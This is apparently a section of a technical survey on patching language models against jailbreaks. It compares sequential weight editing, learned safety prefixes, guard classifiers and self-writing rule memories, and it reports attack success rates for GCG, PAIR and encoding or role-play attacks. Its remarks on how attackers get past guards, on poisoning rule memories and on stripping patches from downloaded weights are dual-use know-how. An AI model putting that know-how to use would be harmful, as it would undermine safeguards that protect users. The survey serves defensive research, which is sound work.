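The most direct evidence on successive jailbreak edits covers only four. Wang, Weng and colleagues applied DELMAN to Llama-2-7B four times in a row, each time for a different category of harmful request, and attacked the model with GCG after every edit. The ASR across HarmBench fell with each edit. When they retested the categories they had already patched, the ASR had not risen, so they found no forgetting.

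The paper's appendix gives the final results against GCG for two such sequences:

| Version of Llama 2 | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42% | 39% | 46% | 45% | 6.89 |
| One edit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6.31 |
| Four edits, first sequence | 3% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6.35 |
| Four edits, second sequence | 4% | 5% | 6% | 0% | 6.64 |

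The models edited four times kept slightly more general ability than the model edited once, but they were easier to attack. Both differences could be due to the number of requests used. Each step of a sequence covered only one category, so the four steps together may have used fewer requests than the 200 in the single edit. The researchers do not explain how the two sequences differed.

A test of four edits to one model against one attack cannot reveal damage that builds up slowly. *EVA* claims to support "efficient, sequential updates", but every experiment in its main text edits a model only once.

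### How a second edit can undo the first

The matrix C protects only the keys of ordinary text. The published DELMAN algorithm does not add the keys of earlier patches to C, so a new patch can overwrite those patches.

In the earlier worked example, the first edit changed W from [1, 0] to [1, 0.5], which raised the output for the key (0, 1) from 0 to 0.5. Suppose a second patch has the key (1, 1) and the target 0. The layer now returns 1.5 for this key, so R is −1.5. With C still at diag(100, 1), the formula gives W′ = [0.993, −0.246]. The output for the second key falls from 1.5 to about 0.75, about half the requested change. But the output for the first key falls from 0.5 to about −0.25, below its original value of 0, so the second patch undoes the first.

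Both keys use the second input, which ordinary text rarely uses. The formula therefore puts almost all of the change in the second weight, which holds the first patch.

A developer can protect the first patch by adding its key to C, as if ordinary text used it. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) do this with edited facts in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*. The outcome depends on how much weight the old key gets:

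| Weight of the first key in C | Output for the first key (0.5 before the second edit) | Output for the second key (1.5 before, target 0) | Share of the second change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.36 | 9% |

With a weight of 10, most of the first patch survives but the second has little effect. With a weight of 1, the result is exactly what the formula would give for both patches calculated together from the released weights, so editing in sequence is not the only problem. For both patches to work fully, the layer's second weight would have to be 1 and its two weights would have to add up to 0. The first weight would then be −1, but it has to stay near 1 for ordinary text. A real layer has thousands of inputs and can usually separate keys better than this. But where keys overlap and their targets differ, the developer still has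 to choose between keeping the old patch and making the new one work.

Reapplying whichever patch has weakened does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer leaves C unchanged and keeps repairing the first and second patches in turn. Each repair partly undoes the other patch, and each round also lowers the first weight by less than 0.01. After about 200 rounds, the output for the ordinary key (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to almost 0. The formula limits how far each edit moves the weights from their current values, but it does not limit their total distance from the released values, so small losses can add up.

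### Thousands of edited facts

Researchers have tested much longer sequences of edits that change facts. In that work, an edit usually means one changed fact, and a single weight update may include 100 edits. DELMAN's four edits were four weight updates, each containing many keys.

An early study, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one fact at a time. With ROME, nearly every edit succeeded until the model suddenly collapsed, after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits. It then forgot most of the edited facts and failed at ordinary language tasks. A single edit caused the collapse. Applying such an edit to a fresh model disabled that model too, and moved its weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

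MEMIT lasted longer, collapsing after about 1,400 edits, and for a different reason. The edit that disabled the model did no such damage when the researchers applied it first, to the unedited model, so the harm came from the whole sequence of edits. This is worrying for jailbreak patches because DELMAN uses MEMIT's formula, and a developer who tested each patch separately on the released model would miss this kind of damage.

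Performance also declined before the collapse. New edits increasingly changed related facts that should have stayed the same, and GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. The fine-tuned model in the same study forgot earlier facts much faster than the models edited with either method, but it never collapsed suddenly. However, it was trained on one fact at a time, which Yang, Tang and colleagues later blamed for much of fine-tuning's poor record.

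Later experiments put 100 facts into each update. Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 edits this way with MEMIT and compared three models on CounterFact, a set of false statements for the model to learn:

| Model | New facts learned | Related facts preserved, before editing | Related facts preserved, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.7% | 78.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-J | 98.6% | 83.1% | 63.6% |
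| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 89.5% | 51.6% |

These scores count a new fact as learned if the model gives it a higher probability than the old one, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. Llama 3, the newest of the three models, did worst. By that standard, it had learned little and had lost nearly all its ability to keep related facts unchanged.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama 3's decline over 20 rounds of 100 edits, also using MEMIT. The edits and the model's general ability both held up well in the early rounds, deteriorated quickly after the tenth, and had collapsed almost entirely by the twentieth. A test that stopped after four rounds, as DELMAN's did, would have missed this decline.

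Using Llama 2 may also have made DELMAN's results look better than they would with another model. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits with MEMIT in batches of 100. At the end, Llama-2-7B still gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one for 81% of the edits, whereas Llama-3-8B did so for 50%, no better than chance.

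### What breaks inside the model

Gupta and colleagues traced the damage partly to the size of the edited matrices, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the norm had grown to more than ten times its original value. A feed-forward layer adds its output to the token's vector, so a much larger matrix can outweigh what the other layers contribute. This helps the model produce the new fact, but the model may need those other contributions for everything else.

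*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the updated weights always grew with the number of updates, whether the updates came from editing formulas or from fine-tuning confined to the same part of the model.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the direction of the changes as well as their size. A method called singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

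W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and outputs the result along u. In Llama 3, the researchers kept only the strongest parts of the feed-forward matrices, enough to make up 5% of the total strength. The model retained about 63% of its original performance on four language tasks. They then added random changes of equal size to different parts, which did serious damage in the strongest parts but made little difference in the weakest.

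Repeated editing gradually rotated the strong directions until they were almost at right angles to the originals. This is good evidence that the rotation contributes to the collapse, but the timing fits less well. The study's overall measure of similarity to the original matrix fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been deteriorating for several rounds. A developer who relied on that measure for warning would get it too late.

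### Remedies that change the update

AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts each update to the null space of the old keys, meaning the directions that those keys do not use. If P is the projection onto these directions, an update of the form ΔP leaves the output for the old keys unchanged. In practice, the developer has to treat rarely used directions as unused. In the worked example, the restriction would mean changing only the second weight, which preserves the output for (1, 0) exactly. But both patches depend on that weight, so protecting ordinary keys does not by itself stop one patch from overwriting another.

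According to Gupta and colleagues, AlphaEdit extended reliable editing from a few hundred facts to about 3,000. In their test of 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit kept the norm of Llama 3's edited matrices to about twice the original value, but the model still deteriorated.

They found that part of the problem was excessive confidence in the new facts. An unedited Llama 3 gives a known fact an average probability of 49%, but after a MEMIT edit it gives the new fact 77%. They therefore stopped the gradient descent that finds the target value as soon as the new fact became the most likely answer in every context used for the edit. The results for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits were:

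| Method | New facts learned, normal | New facts learned, stopped early | Related facts preserved, normal | Related facts preserved, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 88.4% | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| EMMET (ROME in batches) | 85.0% | 93.0% | 49.1% | 55.7% |

Stopping early helped all three methods retain the new facts, but none scored above 57% on related facts, compared with the 89.5% that Jiang and colleagues measured for an unedited Llama 3. A developer who checked only whether the patches still worked would miss this damage.

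Gupta and colleagues' full method, ENCORE, combines early stopping with a limit on norm growth. They report 10,000 edits without any loss of performance on general tasks. However, a limit of this kind weakens the edits. Penalising the size of each change adds a constant to every diagonal entry of C. In the worked example, adding 1 would reduce the first edit from half the requested change to a third.

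REVIVE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, filters another editor's updates by removing any component that reads from or writes to the strongest directions of the original matrix. With this filter, MEMIT made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and reached 83% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions on which unprotected MEMIT degraded rapidly. The researchers also tested 20,000 edits. The filter could cause a problem for refusals that it doesn't cause for facts, because refusal patches share a value. If that value lies partly along a strong output direction, REVIVE would remove that component from every patch.

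Another group of methods rescales the gradients behind each edit, using running statistics from the edits so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this technique, called lifelong normalization, in *More Edits, More Stable*. They found that editors collapsed immediately without it, and that early edits could even help later ones succeed when it was used. They prove that lifelong normalization, combined with a penalty on large updates, keeps the updates bounded and makes them approach right angles to one another, so they interfere less. Right angles may be harder to achieve for jailbreak patches, because two updates that push the output in the same direction can be at right angles only if they respond to different parts of the input, which is harder when their keys overlap.

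### Checking, batching and merging

NSE, a method developed by Jiang and colleagues, measures how far each fact's internal vector is from its target after editing, then re-edits the facts that are still too far off. It calculates every target with the model's original weights, because using the latest edited weights had caused significant degradation. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 96% of cases, and its score on related facts was 88%, almost the same as before editing.

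NSE's loop checks only the current batch. For jailbreaks, a developer could also use the regression suite to find and repair old patches that have failed. This would catch forgetting early, but every repair is another edit. If two patches conflict, the loop could repeatedly fix one and break the other while ordinary knowledge slowly deteriorates, as in the worked example.

Experiments with MEMIT on GPT-J suggest that edits do less damage when they are grouped into fewer, larger updates. The model collapsed after about 1,400 edits made one at a time, but after 2,000 edits in batches of 100 it still gave nearly all the new facts a higher probability than the old ones. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to the same model in a single batch, and these also held well. The comparison is rough because the three experiments differ in other ways.

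A developer could go further and calculate all the patches together from the released weights every time a new one arrives. As with pooled retraining, damage from one version would not pass into the next, although patches could still conflict with each other. Many of the keys and targets from earlier patches could be reused, because the starting model never changes. DELMAN's results are consistent with this approach, since the single large edit blocked more attacks than either sequence of four.

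Merging is an alternative that takes less computation. The developer starts from the released weights to calculate each patch separately, then adds up the changes. The order of the patches doesn't matter, and subtracting a patch removes it cleanly. But adding the changes doesn't account for overlap between patches. In the worked example, the first patch adds 0.5 to the second weight. Merging forty patches with the same key and target would add 20, even though the target is 1. Calculating all forty together would give 0.98. Averaging the changes avoids the overshoot but leaves the output at 0.5, the same as with one patch. Since jailbreak patches share a target and may have similar keys, they seem poorly suited to simple merging.

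### Keeping edits in a side memory

A side memory avoids cumulative damage by leaving the original weights unchanged. It stores a key and value for each edit, and uses the stored value only when the current key is close enough to a stored one. Jiang and colleagues tested one such method, GRACE, on Llama 3. After 2,000 edits, the model preferred 91% of the new facts and wrote almost as fluently as before.

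GRACE's score fell to 0.09% on reworded prompts. This looks too low to take literally, because the unedited model scored 10.6% on the same test and a memory that never activated should have scored about the same. Still, GRACE clearly generalised badly. A jailbreak patch with this weakness would block the reported prompt and little else. Widening the range of keys that activate a stored refusal would block more variants, but also more harmless prompts. The memory also grows with every patch.

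### Whether refusals behave like facts

Refusals may survive repeated editing better than facts do, because DELMAN gives every harmful request the same answer, whereas two new facts usually need different ones. If the second patch in the worked example had the target 2 instead of 0, both patches would raise the output. The second edit would then strengthen the first patch, raising its output from 0.5 to 0.75. Later patches might also need smaller changes, because earlier ones would already have moved the output towards a refusal. These effects could explain why the defences in DELMAN's four-edit test held.

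A developer would also probably make fewer patches than the thousands of edits in the factual experiments. But the comparison should count keys as well as patches. Forty patches with 50 keys each would contain 2,000 keys, the number of edits after which Llama 3 collapsed with MEMIT. With five keys each, the total would be 200, well within the range where the model remained stable. It is not known whether the same limits apply to refusals.

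The overlap that lets patches reinforce one another may also spread refusals to harmless prompts. In the same example, a harmless prompt with the key (1, 0.5) has an output of 1 in the released model, 1.25 after the first patch and 1.38 after the second. Both patches push it towards a refusal, although neither was meant for it. Wang, Weng and colleagues did not measure over-refusal after their successive edits, so their results cannot rule out this effect.

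Early stopping may also suit facts better than refusals. With AlphaEdit, it left the average probability of a new fact in Llama 3 at 33%, which is enough if the correct answer only has to be the most likely one. If a refusal had the same probability, the model would often fail to refuse when it picks its words at random, and an attacker would not have to shift the probabilities far to prevent the refusal. Making refusals more likely requires larger changes, which the remedies are meant to avoid.

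Finally, the factual experiments did not include anyone trying to make the edits fail. NSE's edits to Llama 3 held for 78% of reworded prompts, which is a good score for facts. If a jailbreak patch held equally often and each rewording were an independent attempt, an attacker who tried five would have about a 70% chance of getting past it. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can also learn from their failures. After only one edit, new attacks regained some success against most of *EVA*'s models.

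## Patches kept outside the model's weights

Patches written into the same weights can overwrite one another, whether the developer trains them or calculates them with a formula. A developer can avoid this by leaving the weights alone and putting the patch in a learned input that precedes every request, a guard classifier, or a list of written rules. Each of these adds computation to every request, and some also lose earlier patches as new ones are added.

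### Easy to remove, but paid for on every request

A patch kept outside the weights is easier to withdraw than one trained into them. Suppose patch 12 of 40 blocks ordinary questions from chemistry students. If the developer fine-tuned the patches in one after another, patches 13 to 40 started from weights that already contained patch 12. Subtracting patch 12's changes would leave a combination of patches that nobody has trained or tested, so the safest course is to return to version 11 and redo patches 13 to 40. If patch 12 is outside the weights, the serving software applies it to each request, so the developer can switch it off in the settings and the model will behave as it did without the patch from the next request.

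Whether a developer can remove a single patch depends on how the patches are stored. If each patch is a written rule, the developer can delete one and leave the others in place. A guard classifier trained to detect forty attacks stores what it learned about all of them in one set of weights, so the developer can restore an earlier version of the classifier but cannot remove the patch for just one attack.

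A patch kept outside the weights adds computation to every request for as long as it stays in use, whereas a patch merged into the weights adds none. The extra computation matters little for an emergency fix that lasts two weeks, but it adds up if nobody ever retires the patch.

### A learned prefix

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small external patch, called a safety policy patch. It consists of 50 vectors that the system places before the user's text. The model processes each vector like a token, but training can give the vectors values that match no real word. For Llama-2-7B, the patch is 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

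Training has two stages, and in both of them gradient descent changes only the prefix. In the first, a safer reference model answers a set of prompts, and the prefix learns to make the released model give the same answers. The second stage uses DPO, the method of learning from pairs of good and bad answers that did poorly in the *COPA* experiments. Each pair has a safe answer w from the reference model and an unsafe answer l from the released one. The loss is

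L = −log σ(β · r), where r = log [p⁺(w) / p(w)] − log [p⁺(l) / p(l)]

Here p⁺ is the model's probability of an answer with the prefix, p is its probability without it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the prefix changes neither probability, r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the prefix makes the safe answer ten times as likely and the unsafe one a tenth as likely, r is 4.6. With β = 0.1, as in most of the experiments, the loss then falls to 0.49.

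Both stages seem necessary. After only the first stage, the model wrote fluently but preferred the safe answer in about half the pairs, no better than chance. The second stage alone made the model safer but damaged its writing. The prefix also worked better when it started as the vectors for a short safety instruction, with 82% of test prompts producing no toxic answer, compared with 34% when it started as random numbers.

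The method needs a reference model that already behaves well, which may not exist for a new jailbreak. The developer could probably solve this by sending the reference model the harmful request without the jailbreak and using its refusal as the safe answer. Training the patch also requires gradients through the released model, so a customer who can only send it text cannot make one.

### What the prefix achieved and what it cost

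Arif and colleagues tested three open models that further training had made too compliant. The models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 HarmBench requests. A written safety instruction lowered this to 28–57%, and the prefix lowered it to zero. The prefix also stopped every attempt with PAIR, with a simplified version of GCG, and with a set of known jailbreak templates. Without the prefix, all three attacks had succeeded every time.

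These results look almost too good. PAIR had only five queries per request, and the experiment did not test for over-refusal, so a prefix that made the models refuse nearly everything would have scored just as well. The fluency scores are also odd. For all three models, the patched version and the safer reference model score the same to four decimal places, even though their sample answers differ slightly and the models generated text partly at random. Someone should repeat the experiment before a developer relies on it.

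The comparison with LoRA used a different task, reducing toxic language in Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gets the score, from 0 to 1, of the most toxic of several answers, and toxicity is the average of these scores over all prompts.

| Method | Training time | Toxicity after patching | Added inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 50 vectors | 1.70 hours | 0.24 | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.00 hours | 0.24 | 22.5% |
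| LoRA, rank 16 | 2.32 hours | 0.21 | 24% |

LoRA at rank 16 reduced toxicity slightly more than the prefix, but appears to take almost ten times as much computation to run. That figure applies only while the LoRA matrices stay separate from the model. Once the developer merges them into the weights, LoRA adds no computation at inference, while the prefix still adds 2.5% to every request. The prefix takes 0.62 fewer hours to train, but on the same hardware its extra computation uses up that saving after about 25 hours of serving. A developer would therefore choose a prefix for its small size and easy removal rather than to save computation.

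Attaching the prefix can reduce the model's abilities even though the weights don't change. With the toxicity prefix, scores on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by 0.6 points for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Llama 3, but by 5.4 points for Aya-23, from 49.4% to 44.0%. Unlike damage from fine-tuning, this loss disappears when the developer removes the prefix.

### Prefixes also forget

Arif and colleagues then patched Llama-2-7B for a second problem, gender bias. They tried three ways of combining the patches: training the same prefix on each problem in turn, freezing the first prefix and training a second one placed after it, and averaging two prefixes trained separately. The toxic rate is the share of 120 prompts for which at least one of 25 answers was toxic. The bias score is the share of sentences with gendered words such as "he" or "she".

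| Patch | Toxic rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity prefix only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Bias prefix only | 0% | 0.01 |
| Same prefix trained on both in turn, with replay | 58% | 0.03 |
| Same prefix trained on both in turn, no replay | 58% | 0.09 |
| Two stacked prefixes, with replay | 83% | 0.15 |
| Two averaged prefixes | 100% | 0.60 |

The bias prefix on its own seems to remove toxicity completely, but Arif and colleagues discount this result because text quality had collapsed. In every other combination, the second patch undid some or all of the first. Training the same prefix twice did the least harm, raising the toxic rate by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points on 120 prompts. Replay did not reduce forgetting of the toxicity patch, although half of the second-round examples came from the first problem. It did help with the bias score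 and kept the text more fluent on the toxicity prompts.

The stacked result is surprising because the first prefix was frozen, so nothing could overwrite it. The likely explanation is that the user's text attends to both prefixes. Attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the second prefix leaves less for the first, and the second also adds its own influence. Averaging fails because a point halfway between two learned prefixes need not have any useful effect on the model.

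Adding harmful requests as a third problem made the forgetting worse. The toxic rate reached 85% with one prefix trained on all three problems in turn, 93% with stacked prefixes and 99% with averaged ones. The single prefix and the stacked prefixes worked well on the newest problem, producing safe answers to 94% and 100% of the harmful requests. Averaging the prefixes produced safe answers to 8%, slightly fewer than with no patch.

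This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that "simple concatenation composes specialists into multi-risk patches". Stacking is also concatenation, and it still lost most of the first patch's benefit even though the second prefix was trained alongside the first and replayed its examples. In an appendix, Arif and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot keep all the earlier fixes while adding new ones. The toxicity prefix in this test was also weak. In their main experiment, a prefix for the same model had cut the toxic rate to 12.5%, and it is unclear why this one only reached 43%.

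Jailbreak patches might interfere less with one another than the toxicity and gender-bias patches did, because they are all meant to make the model refuse, whereas reducing toxicity and reducing gender bias require different changes to the text. Nobody has tested this. Even if the patches didn't interfere, stacking many of them would be expensive. Forty prefixes would add 2,000 vectors to the front of every request, which would double the cost of running the model if the cost grew in proportion. Storing the model's intermediate results for the prefixes would avoid some of this cost.

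### Guards that update themselves

Most patches studied so far that leave the model's weights unchanged are updates to a guard classifier, as in the Rapid Response and *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* experiments. A guard can be much smaller than the model it protects, so retraining it takes little compute. The guard in AdaptiveGuard takes about 0.01 seconds to check a prompt and 0.6 seconds for one training step, compared with 1.1 and 2.0 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard.

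Yang and colleagues updated this guard on ten attacks in sequence. It blocked every test prompt when it had trained on all the available examples of each attack. When training on each attack stopped once the guard blocked 95% of that attack's prompts, it did worst on requests encoded in Base64 (86% blocked) and translated into Zulu (92%). Neither version of the test measures forgetting.

The sequence test also lacks a false-alarm rate. Every prompt in the updates was a jailbreak, so nothing in them trained the guard to keep allowing harmless prompts. The F1 score of 0.85 on ordinary prompts comes from separate runs that restarted the guard for each attack and used a test set of 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to find, as is usual, a guard that blocked everything would score 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 0.80, which is exactly what full fine-tuning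 scored. A score of 0.85 is only 0.05 higher, so it is weak evidence that the guard lets harmless prompts through.

AdaptiveGuard trains on prompts it flags as unusual, but in the experiment it trained only on those that really were jailbreaks. The published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one request in a hundred were a jailbreak, only about a fifth of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. With fully automatic updating, the guard would learn to block the rest too, so someone would have to check the labels before training.

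### Six rounds in production

The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* has stronger evidence behind it. The security company Sangfor has run it since April 2026 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An employee spends about two hours confirming each new threat and preparing examples, and software agents do the rest. They generate about 4,000 examples, check them, and keep those the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand.

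Each round trains a new guard from the same base model on all the data kept so far. This is the pooled retraining described earlier, and it is affordable here because the guard is small: fine-tuning takes about six hours on eight H100 processors. The researchers then tested every version on every threat, which gives a full regression matrix. The table shows part of it, as F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

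| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | After its own round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

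No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points between the round that patched it and the last round. Scores on five of six general safety benchmarks were slightly higher at the end than at the start, and the sixth was 0.2 points lower. This is the best evidence so far that patches can accumulate without forgetting, though six rounds is a short series.

The results in the rest of the matrix are less encouraging, because the guard mostly needed a separate patch for each new threat. After five rounds of training on other threats, it scored only 68.7 on mathematical notation, up from 58.0. After the first round, it still scored 24.6 on false claims about territory.

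F1 doesn't show the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but the researchers report both for two of the threats. The original guard caught 42.6% of gambling requests and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless prompts on the subject. After the gambling update, it caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. The original guard already caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but only because it blocked most prompts, including 66.9% of harmless ones. The role-play update cut false alarms to 1.7% and left detection almost unchanged, at 97.7%, so a developer who looked only at ASR would have seen no reason for it.

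The choice of training examples had a large effect on these numbers. Trained only on the examples it found hard, the guard caught about 90% of gambling requests and wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. Adding back some easy examples, mostly of the kind the guard already handled well, produced the better results, which is consistent with the case for replay.

A new version goes into production automatically if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on each earlier threat is no more than five points below the previous version's. The score on an earlier threat could therefore fall by four points in each of six rounds, 24 points in total, without blocking a release. The actual losses were far smaller, but it would be safer to measure the drop from the best score so far.

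Pooled retraining should stay manageable for many rounds. Each round kept between 2,000 and 2,800 examples, and the original guard was trained on about 200,000. Forty rounds would add 80,000 to 112,000 examples. If every run includes the original data, the last would process about one and a half times as much data as the first.

All of these figures come from people involved in building the product, and the main test sets come mostly from Sangfor's own traffic. On attacks reproduced from other researchers' work, the final guard scored somewhat lower, between 92 and 97. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats by itself. The exception used a language with little training data, in which the models that generate the examples are weak. The system examines only single requests or single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

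The same study compared its guard with AdaptiveGuard. AdaptiveGuard never updated for false claims about territory or for misinformation that could cause physical harm, because the requests looked like ordinary text. A detector that looks for unusual wording will miss a plainly written request about a kind of harm it wasn't trained on.

### Rules written while the system runs

A defence memory needs no training at all. The system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* starts with an empty list of rules. When a judge rates the model's answer as harmful, another call to a language model writes a rule that describes the form of the attack, such as role-play nested inside role-play, and tells the model to refuse requests of that form. The rule leaves out the harmful topic, so it can apply to other requests that use the same form of attack.

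For each new request, the system first labels the kind of attack or marks the request as harmless. It then retrieves at most two matching rules, decides how strictly to respond, and adds that decision to the model's instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rules cut the ASR of an attack that hides requests in code from 57% to 1.4%. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, four attack families rarely succeeded after the system had learned its rules from the first batch of 20 prompts.

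Its main attraction is speed, since one successful attack can produce a rule within seconds. A person can also read and delete the rule, but no one checks it before it takes effect. If the judge wrongly rates an answer as harmful, the system may write a rule against a harmless kind of request. The Sangfor researchers kept a human check partly to make their system harder to poison.

Running the memory takes 3.07 times as many model calls as using the model alone, and answers take 1.43 times as long. Each request includes at most two rules, so the model's own instructions do not grow with the list. This limit also helps safety. When the researchers added every rule to every request, more attacks succeeded, apparently because the model could not distinguish the relevant rules from the rest. The step that chooses a label still has to read all the labels, and if none matches, another step reads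 all the rules. With up to four rules per label, forty attack families could produce 160 rules. The researchers did not measure response times with a list that long, and they leave very long runs as an open question.

False refusals did increase as the list grew. With an empty memory, the system refused 3.6% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (9 prompts), the same as the model alone. After it had learned rules for four attack families, it refused 9.6% (24 prompts). The researchers nonetheless claim in the abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the false refusals to the labelling errors described earlier. Those errors may be the cause, but a wrong label does no harm unless there is a rule for it to trigger, so the same errors can cause more refusals as the list grows. The increase averages 1.5 percentage points per family, and even a much smaller average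 would be a serious problem over forty patches.

They also say that the memory withstands an attack designed to avoid triggering its rules, but they give no figures for that test.

### Classifiers in front of current models

Anthropic calls its guard Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the guard should allow or block. A language model generates training examples from the list, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them to screen both what users send and what the main model writes. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

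In the original paper, from early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to inference overhead. That overhead is about as much as unmerged LoRA added in the toxicity experiment, and far more than a prefix added. Anthropic's successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), runs a classifier that needs little computation on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Anthropic reported that this design, together with classifiers that read the main model's internal vectors, needed 40 times less computation than running a full classifier on every exchange, and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

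Screening requests in two stages takes less compute than running the more accurate classifier on all of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first classifier adds 0.5% to the compute for a request, the second adds 20%, and 2% of requests go on to the second stage. The average added compute is then 0.5% + 2% × 20% = 0.9%. Most users notice no delay, though suspicious requests take longer. However, an attack that gets past the first classifier never reaches the more accurate second one.

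Such classifiers can refuse only 0.05% of real traffic and still make frequent mistakes on difficult prompts, because most real requests are nowhere near a forbidden subject. On OR-Bench-Hard, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5. A biology teacher or a security engineer may therefore get far more false refusals than the average user.

### Where users run the model themselves

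A patch kept outside the weights works only if whoever runs the model keeps it switched on. A developer that hosts its own model controls this, and can easily withdraw a patch because it is separate from the weights. For the same reason, someone who downloads the weights and wants harmful answers can run the model without the prefix, the guard or the rules.

Patches kept outside the model's weights can help customers who want a safer model. Arif and colleagues had in mind a company that runs a model on its own machines and wants a fix before the next release. Their patch for Llama-2-7B is a prefix stored in a 4.71-megabyte file, whereas the full model takes about 13 gigabytes, so the vendor can send the patch to thousands of customers at little cost. But it protects a customer only from that customer's own users, and only after the customer has installed it.

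Patching the weights also offers limited protection in this situation, because it does not change the copies people already have. Anyone who downloads the patched version can try to train the refusals away, which took around 100 malicious examples in research cited earlier and is only a little more work than deleting a prefix.

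## Comparing the costs and side effects

The choice between fine-tuning and editing depends on the resources each patch requires, how many attacks it stops and how much it damages the model. *DELMAN* and *EVA* provide the most direct comparison.

### The head-to-head results

Wang, Qiu and colleagues timed five defences for Vicuna-7B on a single A40 graphics processor. Circuit breakers fine-tune a model to disrupt its internal vectors when it starts to produce harmful text. SafeDecoding fine-tunes an extra module that makes refusals more likely as the model writes, which adds 7% to the time needed for every answer. LED is the layer-training method of Zhao and colleagues. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on four sets of requests.

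| Method | Time to make the patch | Average ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 82.1% | 6.77 |
| Editing | 0.4 hours | 6.7% | 6.84 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.6 hours | 10.7% | 6.61 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.0 hours | 7.3% | 5.25 |
| LoRA | 1.5 hours | 23.2% | 5.64 |
| LED | 6.2 hours | 8.8% | 3.70 |

Editing was the quickest method and had the lowest average ASR, but its lead over circuit breakers is within the margin of error. The four sets contain 500 requests, so each average covers 1,500 attack prompts, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference would be plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. LED's average ASR was higher than editing's largely because of one result, 34% for GCG on JailbreakBench. Without that result, the averages would be 6.5% for LED and 5.8% for editing. LoRA clearly blocked fewer attacks than the other methods.

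MT-Bench scores for all five text models give a less flattering picture of editing:

| Model | No patch | Editing | LoRA | Circuit breakers | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.77 | 6.84 | 5.64 | 5.25 | 3.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.89 | 6.31 | 6.90 | 6.05 | 5.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.93 | 7.35 | 7.54 | 5.98 | 7.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.79 | 7.44 | 8.14 | 7.21 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.82 | 8.48 | 8.39 | 7.91 | 7.87 |

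Editing did less damage than circuit breakers or LED on all five models, but LoRA kept more ability than editing on three of them. Both papers print the best score in bold but exclude LoRA from that comparison, which Wang, Weng and colleagues justify by its high ASR. This is reasonable, since a patch that hardly changes the model will also do little damage. But editing is only the least damaging of the strong defences, and the bold type makes it look like the least damaging method overall.

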